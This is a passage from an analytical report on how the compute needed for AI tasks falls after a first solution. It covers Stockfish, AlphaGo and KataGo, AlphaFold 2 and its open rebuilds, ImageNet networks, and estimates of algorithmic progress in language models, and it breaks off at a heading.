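Stockfish used to judge positions by hand-written rules. Since version 12, in 2020, it has mainly used a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, and a move changes only a few of them, so the engine can adjust the first layer's totals instead of recomputing them for every position. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

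Stockfish 12 won about ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. The developers removed the last hand-written rules with Stockfish 16.1.

An engine that evaluates positions with a neural network does more work per position but needs to examine fewer of them. In *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, forum user cpeters (2021) limited Stockfish 13 to the speed of a 45-megahertz machine, where it examined only about 300 positions a second, or about one every 150,000 clock cycles. It still beat the Tasc R30, an old dedicated chess computer, by 41.5 points to 0.5. Its transposition table used only 8 megabytes of memory, though the network itself takes more.

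Training the network takes a lot of computing. Stockfish 18's training could draw on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and Stockfish 19's on hundreds of billions. Part of the later engines' efficiency therefore comes from computing that other machines did in advance.

Testing changes to Stockfish also takes a great deal of computing. When a developer proposes a change, Fishtest uses volunteers' computers to play the new version against the old one. The project keeps the change only if the new version does well enough, which can take tens of thousands of games to determine. By November 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time on 10.3 billion games, or about a minute per game. Stockfish gained 120 points in 2013, Fishtest's first year.

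No chess team in 1997 could have afforded that many experiments, so some of the progress that appears algorithmic in a fixed-hardware comparison also depended on cheap computers.

Stockfish is still improving quickly at the top level. According to its developers, version 17, released in 2024, can analyze games at least six times faster than version 14, released in 2021, at roughly the same quality. The time needed for analysis therefore halved every 1.2 years or less. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over 17, partly because its network now receives information about which pieces are under threat. On the most powerful machines it can examine over 500 million positions a second, more than Deep Blue did. Version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more points. It added inputs about pairs of pawns, and its training now accounts for the rounding of numbers that speeds up the network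 during play.

Nearly all of this work aims for play far above Kasparov's level. Hippke says developers mostly test engines in quick games, at a few million positions per move. He thinks nobody tunes an engine for much less than that, though he suggested asking a Stockfish developer. If he is right, the speedup at the 1997 level is mostly a by-product of work on stronger play, and a team that tried to minimize the computation needed for champion-level chess could probably achieve a larger one.

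## Go and protein structure after AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

Chess programs were already beating champions before they used neural networks. In Go and protein structure prediction, large neural networks produced the first solution, so both training compute and inference compute need to be tracked.

### Playing Go on fewer chips

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in March 2016. One of its neural networks suggested moves and another predicted the winner.

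Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give the hardware that each version used to play. The ratings are approximate readings from their chart:

| Version | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,700 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | over 5,000 |

Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo's efficiency gains to hardware and, "more recently", to algorithms. The switch from GPUs to TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, cut the chips' rated power from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000. Then, within about a year of the match with Lee Sedol, a later version called Master needed a twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee and was about 1,100 Elo points stronger.

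The factor of twelve is only a rough measure of the speedup, because TPU generations differ in speed, and it leaves out the gain in strength. By the Elo formula, Master would score 99.8% against AlphaGo Lee, so it could have matched the older version with a much shorter search.

AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one and dropped "rollouts", the fast random games that earlier programs played out to judge a position. It also learned without any human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

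### Training Go programs with less computing

AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, used one method for chess, Go and shogi. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it went from random play to superhuman play within 24 hours. Running 5,000 TPUs for 24 hours is equivalent to running a single chip for about 14 years.

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, set out to train a strong Go program with far less computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed ELF's strength after 19 days of training on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years.

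That is about a fifty-fold reduction on the same type of chip. KataGo also won all three of its 400-game matches against ELF, with 239, 246 and 254 wins, so it reached the old standard. Wu also compared the number of positions each network evaluated in training, weighted by network size, which roughly removes differences in hardware and programming skill. This comparison again showed a reduction of about fifty-fold.

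All these programs learn in the same loop. The program plays itself, searching ahead before each move, and every step of the search, called a playout, adds a position for the network to evaluate. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. To find out what his changes contributed, Wu removed them one at a time in two-day training runs and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength:

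| Change | What it does | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search length | Searches most moves briefly, to finish more games, and learns moves only from the long searches | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from what the network learns | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
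| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gets an extra lesson from each position | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | Shows the network where a game was lost, as well as that it was lost | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs | Points out features such as stones that are open to a common type of capture | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, the speedups come to about 9.1 times. The four changes that would carry over to other games contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on Go contribute a factor of 2.6.

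This leaves a factor of about 5.5 without a measured cause. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the benefit of his changes, since several were still becoming more valuable when the runs ended, and that some of the difference comes from infrastructure and implementation. Two other differences probably matter too. ELF used 1,600 playouts for every move, while KataGo averaged 225 at first and 400 later. KataGo also began with a small network that took about a 24th as much compute to run as its final one, and moved to the full size only after a week.

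The fifty-fold figure depends on using ELF as the starting point. Compared with Leela Zero, which used computing donated by volunteers, the gain was about tenfold. This comparison is very rough, because Wu did not count the computing used for ELF's networks, which supplied some of Leela Zero's training data, and because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's run.

KataGo's developers later used the efficiency gains to train stronger networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo passed ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, while its latest networks had taken over 15,000, about thirty times as much. Total training compute therefore rose even though reaching a fixed level took less. The methods may not transfer fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as its closest precedent but notes that playing more games to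 the end, which helps in Go, is not necessarily the best use of compute in chess.

### What AlphaFold 2 solved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. When Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) published *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, scientists had determined the structures of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Simulating the physics of folding took too much computing even for medium-sized proteins.

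Every two years, the organizers of an assessment called CASP ask teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. At CASP14, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 was usually off by less than the width of one.

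It works in three stages:

1. **Search.** The program looks through databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape.
2. **Network.** A neural network turns these sequences into positions for the atoms, and feeds its answer back through itself several times to improve it.
3. **Refinement.** A physics program shifts the atoms slightly to remove impossible bonds and collisions. This does not improve the accuracy scores, so users who can tolerate small flaws can skip it.

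Some of the early waste was in the network stage. For CASP14, DeepMind ran the main part of the network several times for each protein, with different random samples of the related sequences, and combined the results. Jumper and colleagues later found that using a single sample was about as accurate and made the network eight times faster. The time for a protein of 384 amino acids fell from 9.2 minutes to 1.1 minutes on one V100. This speedup came about a year after the competition and required only a check on whether the extra work was necessary.

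### Faster search, or none

With the network that fast, the slow part became the search, which could take hours for one protein and needed over two terabytes of storage. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a search using MMseqs2, which was 40 to 60 times faster. Much of the gain comes from searching 29.3 million representative sequences instead of all 277.5 million in one database, then looking more closely at the groups whose representatives match.

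Predicting a single structure became about five times faster overall. If the search became fifty times faster and nothing else changed, the search had taken about four-fifths of the original time. Accuracy hardly changed. On the CASP14 proteins, ColabFold had an average TM-score of 0.887 and AlphaFold 2 had 0.888, where 1 is a perfect match. ColabFold did better on the hardest group, 0.826 against 0.790, but its developers had tuned the search on those proteins.

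Accuracy held up partly because the network doesn't need every related sequence. Jumper and colleagues found that it does much worse with fewer than about 30 but improves little beyond about 100.

The gain was larger for big batches of proteins. Mirdita and colleagues predicted all 1,762 of a microbe's proteins under 1,000 amino acids long in 48 hours on one GPU. They estimated that this was about 90 times faster than AlphaFold 2, whose time they extrapolated from 50 proteins. The extra speed came from engineering, such as not recompiling the program for each protein, and from stopping work on a protein once the network's confidence score reached 85 out of 100. The average confidence on those 50 proteins was 88.78, compared with 89.75 for AlphaFold 2.

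By 2025, MMseqs2 could run the homology search on GPUs. *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2* reports that ColabFold with this search is 31.8 times faster than the standard AlphaFold 2 pipeline. Some of that speedup comes from hardware, since the original search ran on CPUs.

Meta's ESMFold eliminated the search by using a language model trained on protein sequences, much as chatbots are trained on text. The model had already learned many of the patterns that a search would find. ESMFold was 60 times faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. Meta used it to predict 617 million structures in two weeks on about 2,000 GPUs, or about four GPU-seconds each. About 365 million of the predictions had good confidence. Part of the speedup comes from work done in advance, when the language model was trained.

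### Training AlphaFold 2 again

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. It published the finished network but not the training code, so other groups rebuilt the training process and then sped it up. They reduced the number of days training took more than the amount of computing it used.

In *FastFold*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) cut AlphaFold 2's training time from 11 days to 67 hours, mainly by spreading the work over 256 and later 512 GPUs. Chip-hours fell from 33,792 on TPUs to 20,738 on Nvidia A100s. Because those chips differ, a fairer comparison is with OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2. They estimated that OpenFold would need 25,774 chip-hours on the same A100s, so FastFold saved about 20%.

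Even that is uncertain, because *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) puts its full training at about 50,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the estimate in *FastFold*.

*ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski et al., 2024) reduced the first phase of training from seven days to ten hours, using 2,080 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Each training step took 0.65 seconds, about six times faster than the 4.07 seconds of the standard version on H100s. Part of that speedup came from splitting each protein across eight GPUs. With one GPU per protein, a step took 1.80 seconds, so the saving in computing was about 2.3-fold. Using more GPUs shortened training but took more computing in total. NVIDIA says the same training took 12.4 hours on 1,056 GPUs, or about 13,000 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 21,000 for the ten-hour run.

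The same caution applies to using the network. For a protein of 2,560 amino acids, Cheng and colleagues cut the time from 1,511 seconds on one GPU to 154 seconds on four. That is almost ten times faster, but it uses only about 2.5 times less GPU time.

Accepting slightly lower accuracy saved far more computation. Ahdritz and colleagues found that OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the training. Trained briefly on only 1,000 protein chains, it scored 0.64 on lDDT, a measure of local accuracy where 1 is perfect. The first AlphaFold, which won the previous CASP in 2018, had a median of 0.62 after training on over 100,000 chains. The test proteins were different, but the comparison still suggests that the AlphaFold 2 design needed far less data to reach the earlier standard.

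OpenFold was not a fully independent second solution, though, because its training data included 270,000 structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted. Training a model from scratch to make those predictions would have cost too much. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the fully trained OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 on proteins from the 2022 assessment, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

### Distillation and smaller networks

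AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, and it made prediction require more computation again. It uses a method called diffusion, which starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them toward a structure in about 200 steps. Since 2025 several groups have tried to remove most of those steps.

One way is distillation, in which a copy of the network learns to jump straight to about where the original's many small steps would have led. *Blitz* (Mathew, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) reduced AlphaFold 3 and a similar model, Boltz-2, from 200 diffusion steps to 8. That is 25 times fewer, but the search and the rest of the network take as much computing as before. *DCFold* (2026) uses distillation both to reach a single diffusion step and to shorten the part of the network that comes before diffusion. It reports up to 15 times less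 computing per prediction, with accuracy equal to or better than AlphaFold 3's.

Developers can also remove parts of the network. *Protenix-Mini* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from an open version of AlphaFold 3 and found that some of its layers contributed nothing to the final prediction. The smaller version uses two diffusion steps and can replace the search for related sequences with a protein language model. Its successor, *Protenix-Mini+* (Qiang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), reports an efficiency improvement of over 90% and a loss of about 3% in local accuracy on single proteins with few known relatives. If that means 90% less computing, it is a tenfold gain.

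These models are hard to rank. Mathew and colleagues point out that the published results for methods with few steps use different benchmarks and scoring procedures, so they ran their own comparison.

Another kind of distillation uses a large model's answers as training data. Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) trained a much simpler network on around 160,000 experimental structures and about 9 million predicted ones, most of them from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The predicted structures are part of the reason Apple could leave out much of AlphaFold 2's special design. The smallest version has 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), runs on a laptop, and reaches about 90% of the performance of the largest, which has 3 billion. But every version also needs a separate language model with 3 billion parameters to read the sequence, so the smallest uses about 3.1 billion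 in total.

### Looking up stored answers

For most known proteins, users no longer have to run a network, because they can download a predicted structure in seconds from a free database that DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) publish. Version 6 holds 241,070,489 structures, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

At about one GPU-minute each, the 241 million predictions take around 4 million GPU-hours to compute, over a hundred times the 33,792 TPU-hours used to train AlphaFold 2. This is a rough estimate, because the chips differ and the time per prediction depends on the length of the protein. For a model used this heavily, reducing inference compute matters much more than reducing training compute.

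Stored answers help only when people keep asking the same questions. A newly designed protein is not in the database, and the list of known proteins also changes. Between versions 4 and 6 of the database, EMBL-EBI added 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million. Combinations of proteins are a bigger problem, because the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes allow about 200 million pairs. In March 2026 EMBL-EBI added millions of predicted complexes (groups of proteins that bind together), a small fraction of those possible. Much of an AGI's work would also be new each time, so it could probably reuse few stored answers.

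### Where the savings came from

These cases show several kinds of saving, and they are not equally good evidence about algorithms:

| Case | Saving | Accuracy or strength | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, the six tested changes | 9 times, in training | Same | New ideas |
| AlphaFold 2 with one sample | 8 times, in running the network | Almost the same | Dropping unnecessary work |
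| ColabFold, single proteins | 5 times, in use | Almost the same | A faster search method |
| ScaleFold, one GPU per protein | 2.3 times, in training | Same design | Engineering |
| DCFold | Up to 15 times, in use | Same or better | Distillation |
| ESMFold | 60 times, in use | Lower | Training done in advance, and lower accuracy |
| OpenFold, stopped early | 33 times, in training | About 90% of final | Lower accuracy |

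Multiplying the rows together would overstate the total saving because several of the methods remove the same work. Only the rows with unchanged accuracy count as algorithmic speedups. DCFold's saving is measured against AlphaFold 3, a later model that uses more compute than AlphaFold 2, the first solution.

KataGo passed ELF less than two years after AlphaZero, so a fifty-fold reduction means the computing needed halved at least every four months or so. ColabFold's fivefold gain on single proteins came ten months after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which is also a halving time of about four months. Progress on protein structure then seems to have slowed. Between ColabFold's fivefold gain in 2022 and the 31.8-fold gain with GPU search in 2025, the halving time was about 15 months, even with better-suited hardware. Each of these rates is based on only two data points.

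Many of the efficiency gains came from people who had little computing power. Wu had fewer than 30 GPUs, and ColabFold's developers wanted biologists without powerful computers to be able to use AlphaFold 2. ColabFold's developers could start from the original network because DeepMind had released it. DeepMind had not released AlphaZero, so Facebook used 74 GPU-years to reproduce something like it before Wu had an open program to beat. If the first AGI's developer keeps the model private, only the developer's own staff and AI systems will be able to improve it in this way.

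## Image recognition and language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are closer to AGI than any other system covered here. Their efficiency is harder to measure because researchers have mostly inferred it from published results and seldom retrained old models to a fixed standard. The image recognition record starts earlier and is simpler.

### Image recognition

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard for labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. For 79.1% of the photographs, the right label was among its five best guesses. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI worked out how little training compute later networks needed to reach the same score. The unit in this table is the work of a machine that does a trillion operations a second for a day:

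| Network | Date | Training compute | Reduction since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44 times |

A 44-fold reduction in training compute over seven years means the compute halved about every 15 months. Inference compute fell at a similar rate. Five years after AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with an eighteenth of the compute per image.

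Hernandez and Brown found faster gains over shorter periods. In translation, a 2017 design matched a 2014 system with 61 times less training compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions, and three months later a retrained version surpassed the original with a fifth of the compute.

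Hernandez and Brown suggested that in some AI research, a new capability first takes a great deal of compute, and refined versions then deliver it with much less. This is close to the premise that first solutions are inefficient, but they had only a handful of tasks and did not know how far the trend would apply to others. They also counted only the final training run, so the 0.069 figure for EfficientNet leaves out the compute used in the automated search through many candidate networks that produced its basic design.

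In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes the 15-month halving time from AlexNet's record, so the two results are consistent.

### Inferring a rate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's date, size, amount of training text and score at predicting the next word in standard samples.

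They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's errors to the resources its developers used:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that each parameter and each word of text counts for more as methods improve. A model from a later year behaves as if N and D were larger than they are, and the advantage grows exponentially with the date. The computer finds the growth rates that best fit the scores. If the text needed for a given loss halves every T_D months and the parameters needed halve every T_N months, then the compute needed halves every

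1 / (1/T_D + 1/T_N) months.

For example, 12 months for text and 28 months for parameters would give 8.4 months for compute.

Their preferred version of the model gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The rate in this study comes from comparing different models that different people built for different reasons, so it depends on the formula being right. Nobody ran an old model and a new one to the same score, the way Koch and colleagues did with solvers. It is also hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, because both grew together. When Ho and colleagues left out the Transformers, the type of network that has dominated since 2017, the estimate was still 8.8 months, but the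 interval became so wide that the data could no longer rule out zero progress.

Their trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warn that the study is not good evidence that tiny models can now match large ones. The total is also very sensitive to the rate, since nine years of halving every 8.4 months gives only about a 7,400-fold gain.

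### Newer estimates

Next-word prediction is a poor guide to what people now want from language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They modeled a system's capability C as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated k from families of models that share a recipe, namely three generations of Meta's Llama. It came to 0.168 on average, while b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year. Llama 2 alone would give four times a year and Llama 3.1 would give twenty, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

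In 2026 Epoch AI reviewed these estimates along with two others, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 8 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 5 months |
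| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 | 3 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 4 months |

The range in the first row is wider than the original because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. Whitfill raised a more basic objection, that the estimate depends on the false assumption that all laboratories are equally good at any given date. He argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

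Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a severalfold yearly gain is likely, because different methods give similar results. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason at length. Developers rarely publish how much compute that stage uses.

### Falling prices

The best evidence on inference compute comes from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with the lowest price offered for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token (a token is a word or part of one) by the number of tokens each model used. This matters because newer models often cost less per token but generate far more tokens while reasoning.

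At a fixed score, the price of running a benchmark fell five to ten times a year. To find out how much of this came from better algorithms, they removed two other causes:

1. **Competition.** A company with a strong private model can charge well above its costs, and rivals then force the price down. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so its price should stay close to cost. On a set of competition mathematics problems, prices fell 11.7 times a year for all models and 4.7 times for public ones.
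2. **Hardware.** The cost of a given amount of computing fell about 30% a year. Dividing 4.7 by the matching factor of 1.43 leaves about 3.3.

The same method gave a gain of 3.2 times a year on a set of graduate-level science questions. An algorithmic gain of about three times a year means a halving time of seven or eight months. The 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to 7.9 times a year, and the estimates cover only models that were the cheapest for their score when they came out. When every public model is included, there is no gain on the science questions. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers had goals other than a low price on these tests.

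The price of reaching a given score on the science questions fell faster for higher scores, by a factor of 31 a year for the highest and 1.7 a year for the lowest. This fits the pattern of an inefficient first solution followed by rapid improvement, but prices for the highest scores may also have fallen faster because they included the largest profit margins at first.

While the price of a fixed capability fell, the price of the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers used more computing to reach higher scores.

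### A puzzle test and a rerun of GPT-2

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, far above earlier models, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle.

A year later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle. That is roughly 250 times cheaper, so the cost halved every six or seven weeks on average.

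The o3 run was an unusually wasteful starting point, though, because it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. With six attempts, the same model scored 75.7% using 1/172 as much computing, so most of the $3,000 paid for the last twelve points. The comparison is also between prices rather than amounts of computing, and the later model's developers had a year to prepare for a well-known test.

The best-known fixed target for training is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) cites figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Training Karpathy's nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73.

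That is about 600 times cheaper in seven years, so the cost halved every nine months. Byrnes guesses that this factor is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. Without the hardware improvement, the cost would have fallen 100-fold, halving about every 13 months.

The modded-nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a set prediction error on fixed hardware, eight H100s. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes, and by January 2025 the record was under three minutes. The record time halved about every two months, much faster than any estimate for the field as a whole.

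The contest started from plain code that nobody had tuned for speed, and everyone was tuning for one small target. Some records had little to do with new ideas, such as a 9% gain that came from installing a newer version of the software library PyTorch. A commenter on Byrnes's post found a clear break at the twelfth record, when contestants adopted a faster way of computing attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates words to one another. The time fell by about 43% with each doubling of the number of records before the break, and by about 31% afterward.

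### Three similar rates

Byrnes noticed that three well-known claims are nearly identical. Epoch AI's first estimate had training compute halving every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about four times a year, which means a halving time of six months. The price study found three times a year, or seven and a half months. Byrnes argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because the claims describe different things:

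- The eight-month figure mostly reflects two old inventions that became more valuable as models grew.
- Amodei's figure probably counts some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers the share of their capacity that it can use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the company has only kept the efficiency it had, and the growth in chips already appears in the hardware total.
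- The price figure describes inference. Byrnes credits most of it to distillation from ever better large models.

He thinks better learning algorithms, not counting the Transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the same result takes over two years to halve.

Byrnes says he is no expert on training language models, and commenters disputed several of his numbers. One pointed out that the published share of chip capacity in use has stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019, so engineering cannot have contributed much to a long-run trend, and Byrnes changed that part of his post. Another argued that training models to reason should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model with that training can match a much larger one without it. Byrnes replied that the eight-month and six-month claims were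 not about such methods. That clarifies what the claims meant, but the commenter has a point about AGI, because estimating what an equally capable system will cost requires counting every method that lets a smaller model do the same work.

### Gains that grow with scale

The argument about old inventions comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without improvements published up to 2023, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half of the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch to the Transformer, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined saving was smaller because several improvements overlapped.

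The 7.9 applied to a very low standard. When Gundlach and colleagues set a harder target, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, rose to 29 times. To see why, suppose an old design's error (above a minimum that no model can beat) is a × C^(−p) at training compute C, and a new design's error is b × C^(−q). To match the new design, the old one needs compute C_old such that a × C_old^(−p) = b × C^(−q). The advantage of the new design is therefore

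C_old / C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If q is 1.25 times p, the advantage grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in C, even without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budgets of 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. A factor of 352 came from the Transformer, 3.7 from correcting an earlier mistake about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and 2.6 from everything else. The Transformer and the correction make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

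The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. For example, one improvement to Transformers, known as mixture of experts, halves the compute needed. Across a series of modern Transformers with growing budgets and only this improvement, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Modern methods can match a small LSTM with about one-eighth of the compute. They save a factor of thousands only when the alternative is reaching 2023 performance with an LSTM, which nobody would do. Christiano's two chess matches differed in the same way.

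Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of published methods and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs for the text it has already processed. Researchers first tried it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. Several large models later used it because they were short of memory. In his own tests, it saved no training compute, while three methods that work at any size together cut compute by a factor of 3.5. He credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale.

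If the biggest improvements show up only in big models, researchers need a lot of compute to find them. Tom Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips.

The experiments behind the scale argument are small. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and their projection to 2023 budgets extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI quotes a total of over 20,000 from an earlier version of the study, which used a somewhat larger budget, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen newer methods that the study did not test, including the Muon optimizer,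 which he credits with about a twofold saving. Gundlach and colleagues say they meant to explain progress only up to 2023.

Another commenter doubted that the eight-month estimate contains the error Byrnes describes, because the data after 2018 include many Transformers of different sizes and dates, which should allow the fit to separate the effects of size and date. That is right in principle, but size and date rise together so closely in these data that the fit may not separate them well.

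### Better data

The estimates also count improvements in the training text as algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that better text accounts for most of the total. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more of it and use large models to generate examples for smaller ones. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms themselves had recently begun to contribute more, as reinforcement learning became effective for language models.

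For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

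Those two factors multiply to 44, but changing both together gave an efficiency gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects predicts the test scores well, but the savings in compute clearly overlap. At 1.57 times a year, the compute needed halves every 18 months, which is more than twice as long as the 2024 estimate for language models and close to the figure for AlexNet.

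They give reasons to expect a larger gain at the leading laboratories. The models they trained were tiny by current standards, and some recipes were designed to keep very large training runs stable, which saves no computation in a small run. The gain could also be smaller, because careful filtering may help small models most, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the text collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much better selection can help.

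Differences in data also make a model's date a poor measure of its quality. One commenter on Byrnes's post noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of openly published models from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence that Gopher had better algorithms. Byrnes thought the data were a more likely cause, because Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books.

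### Comparing models directly

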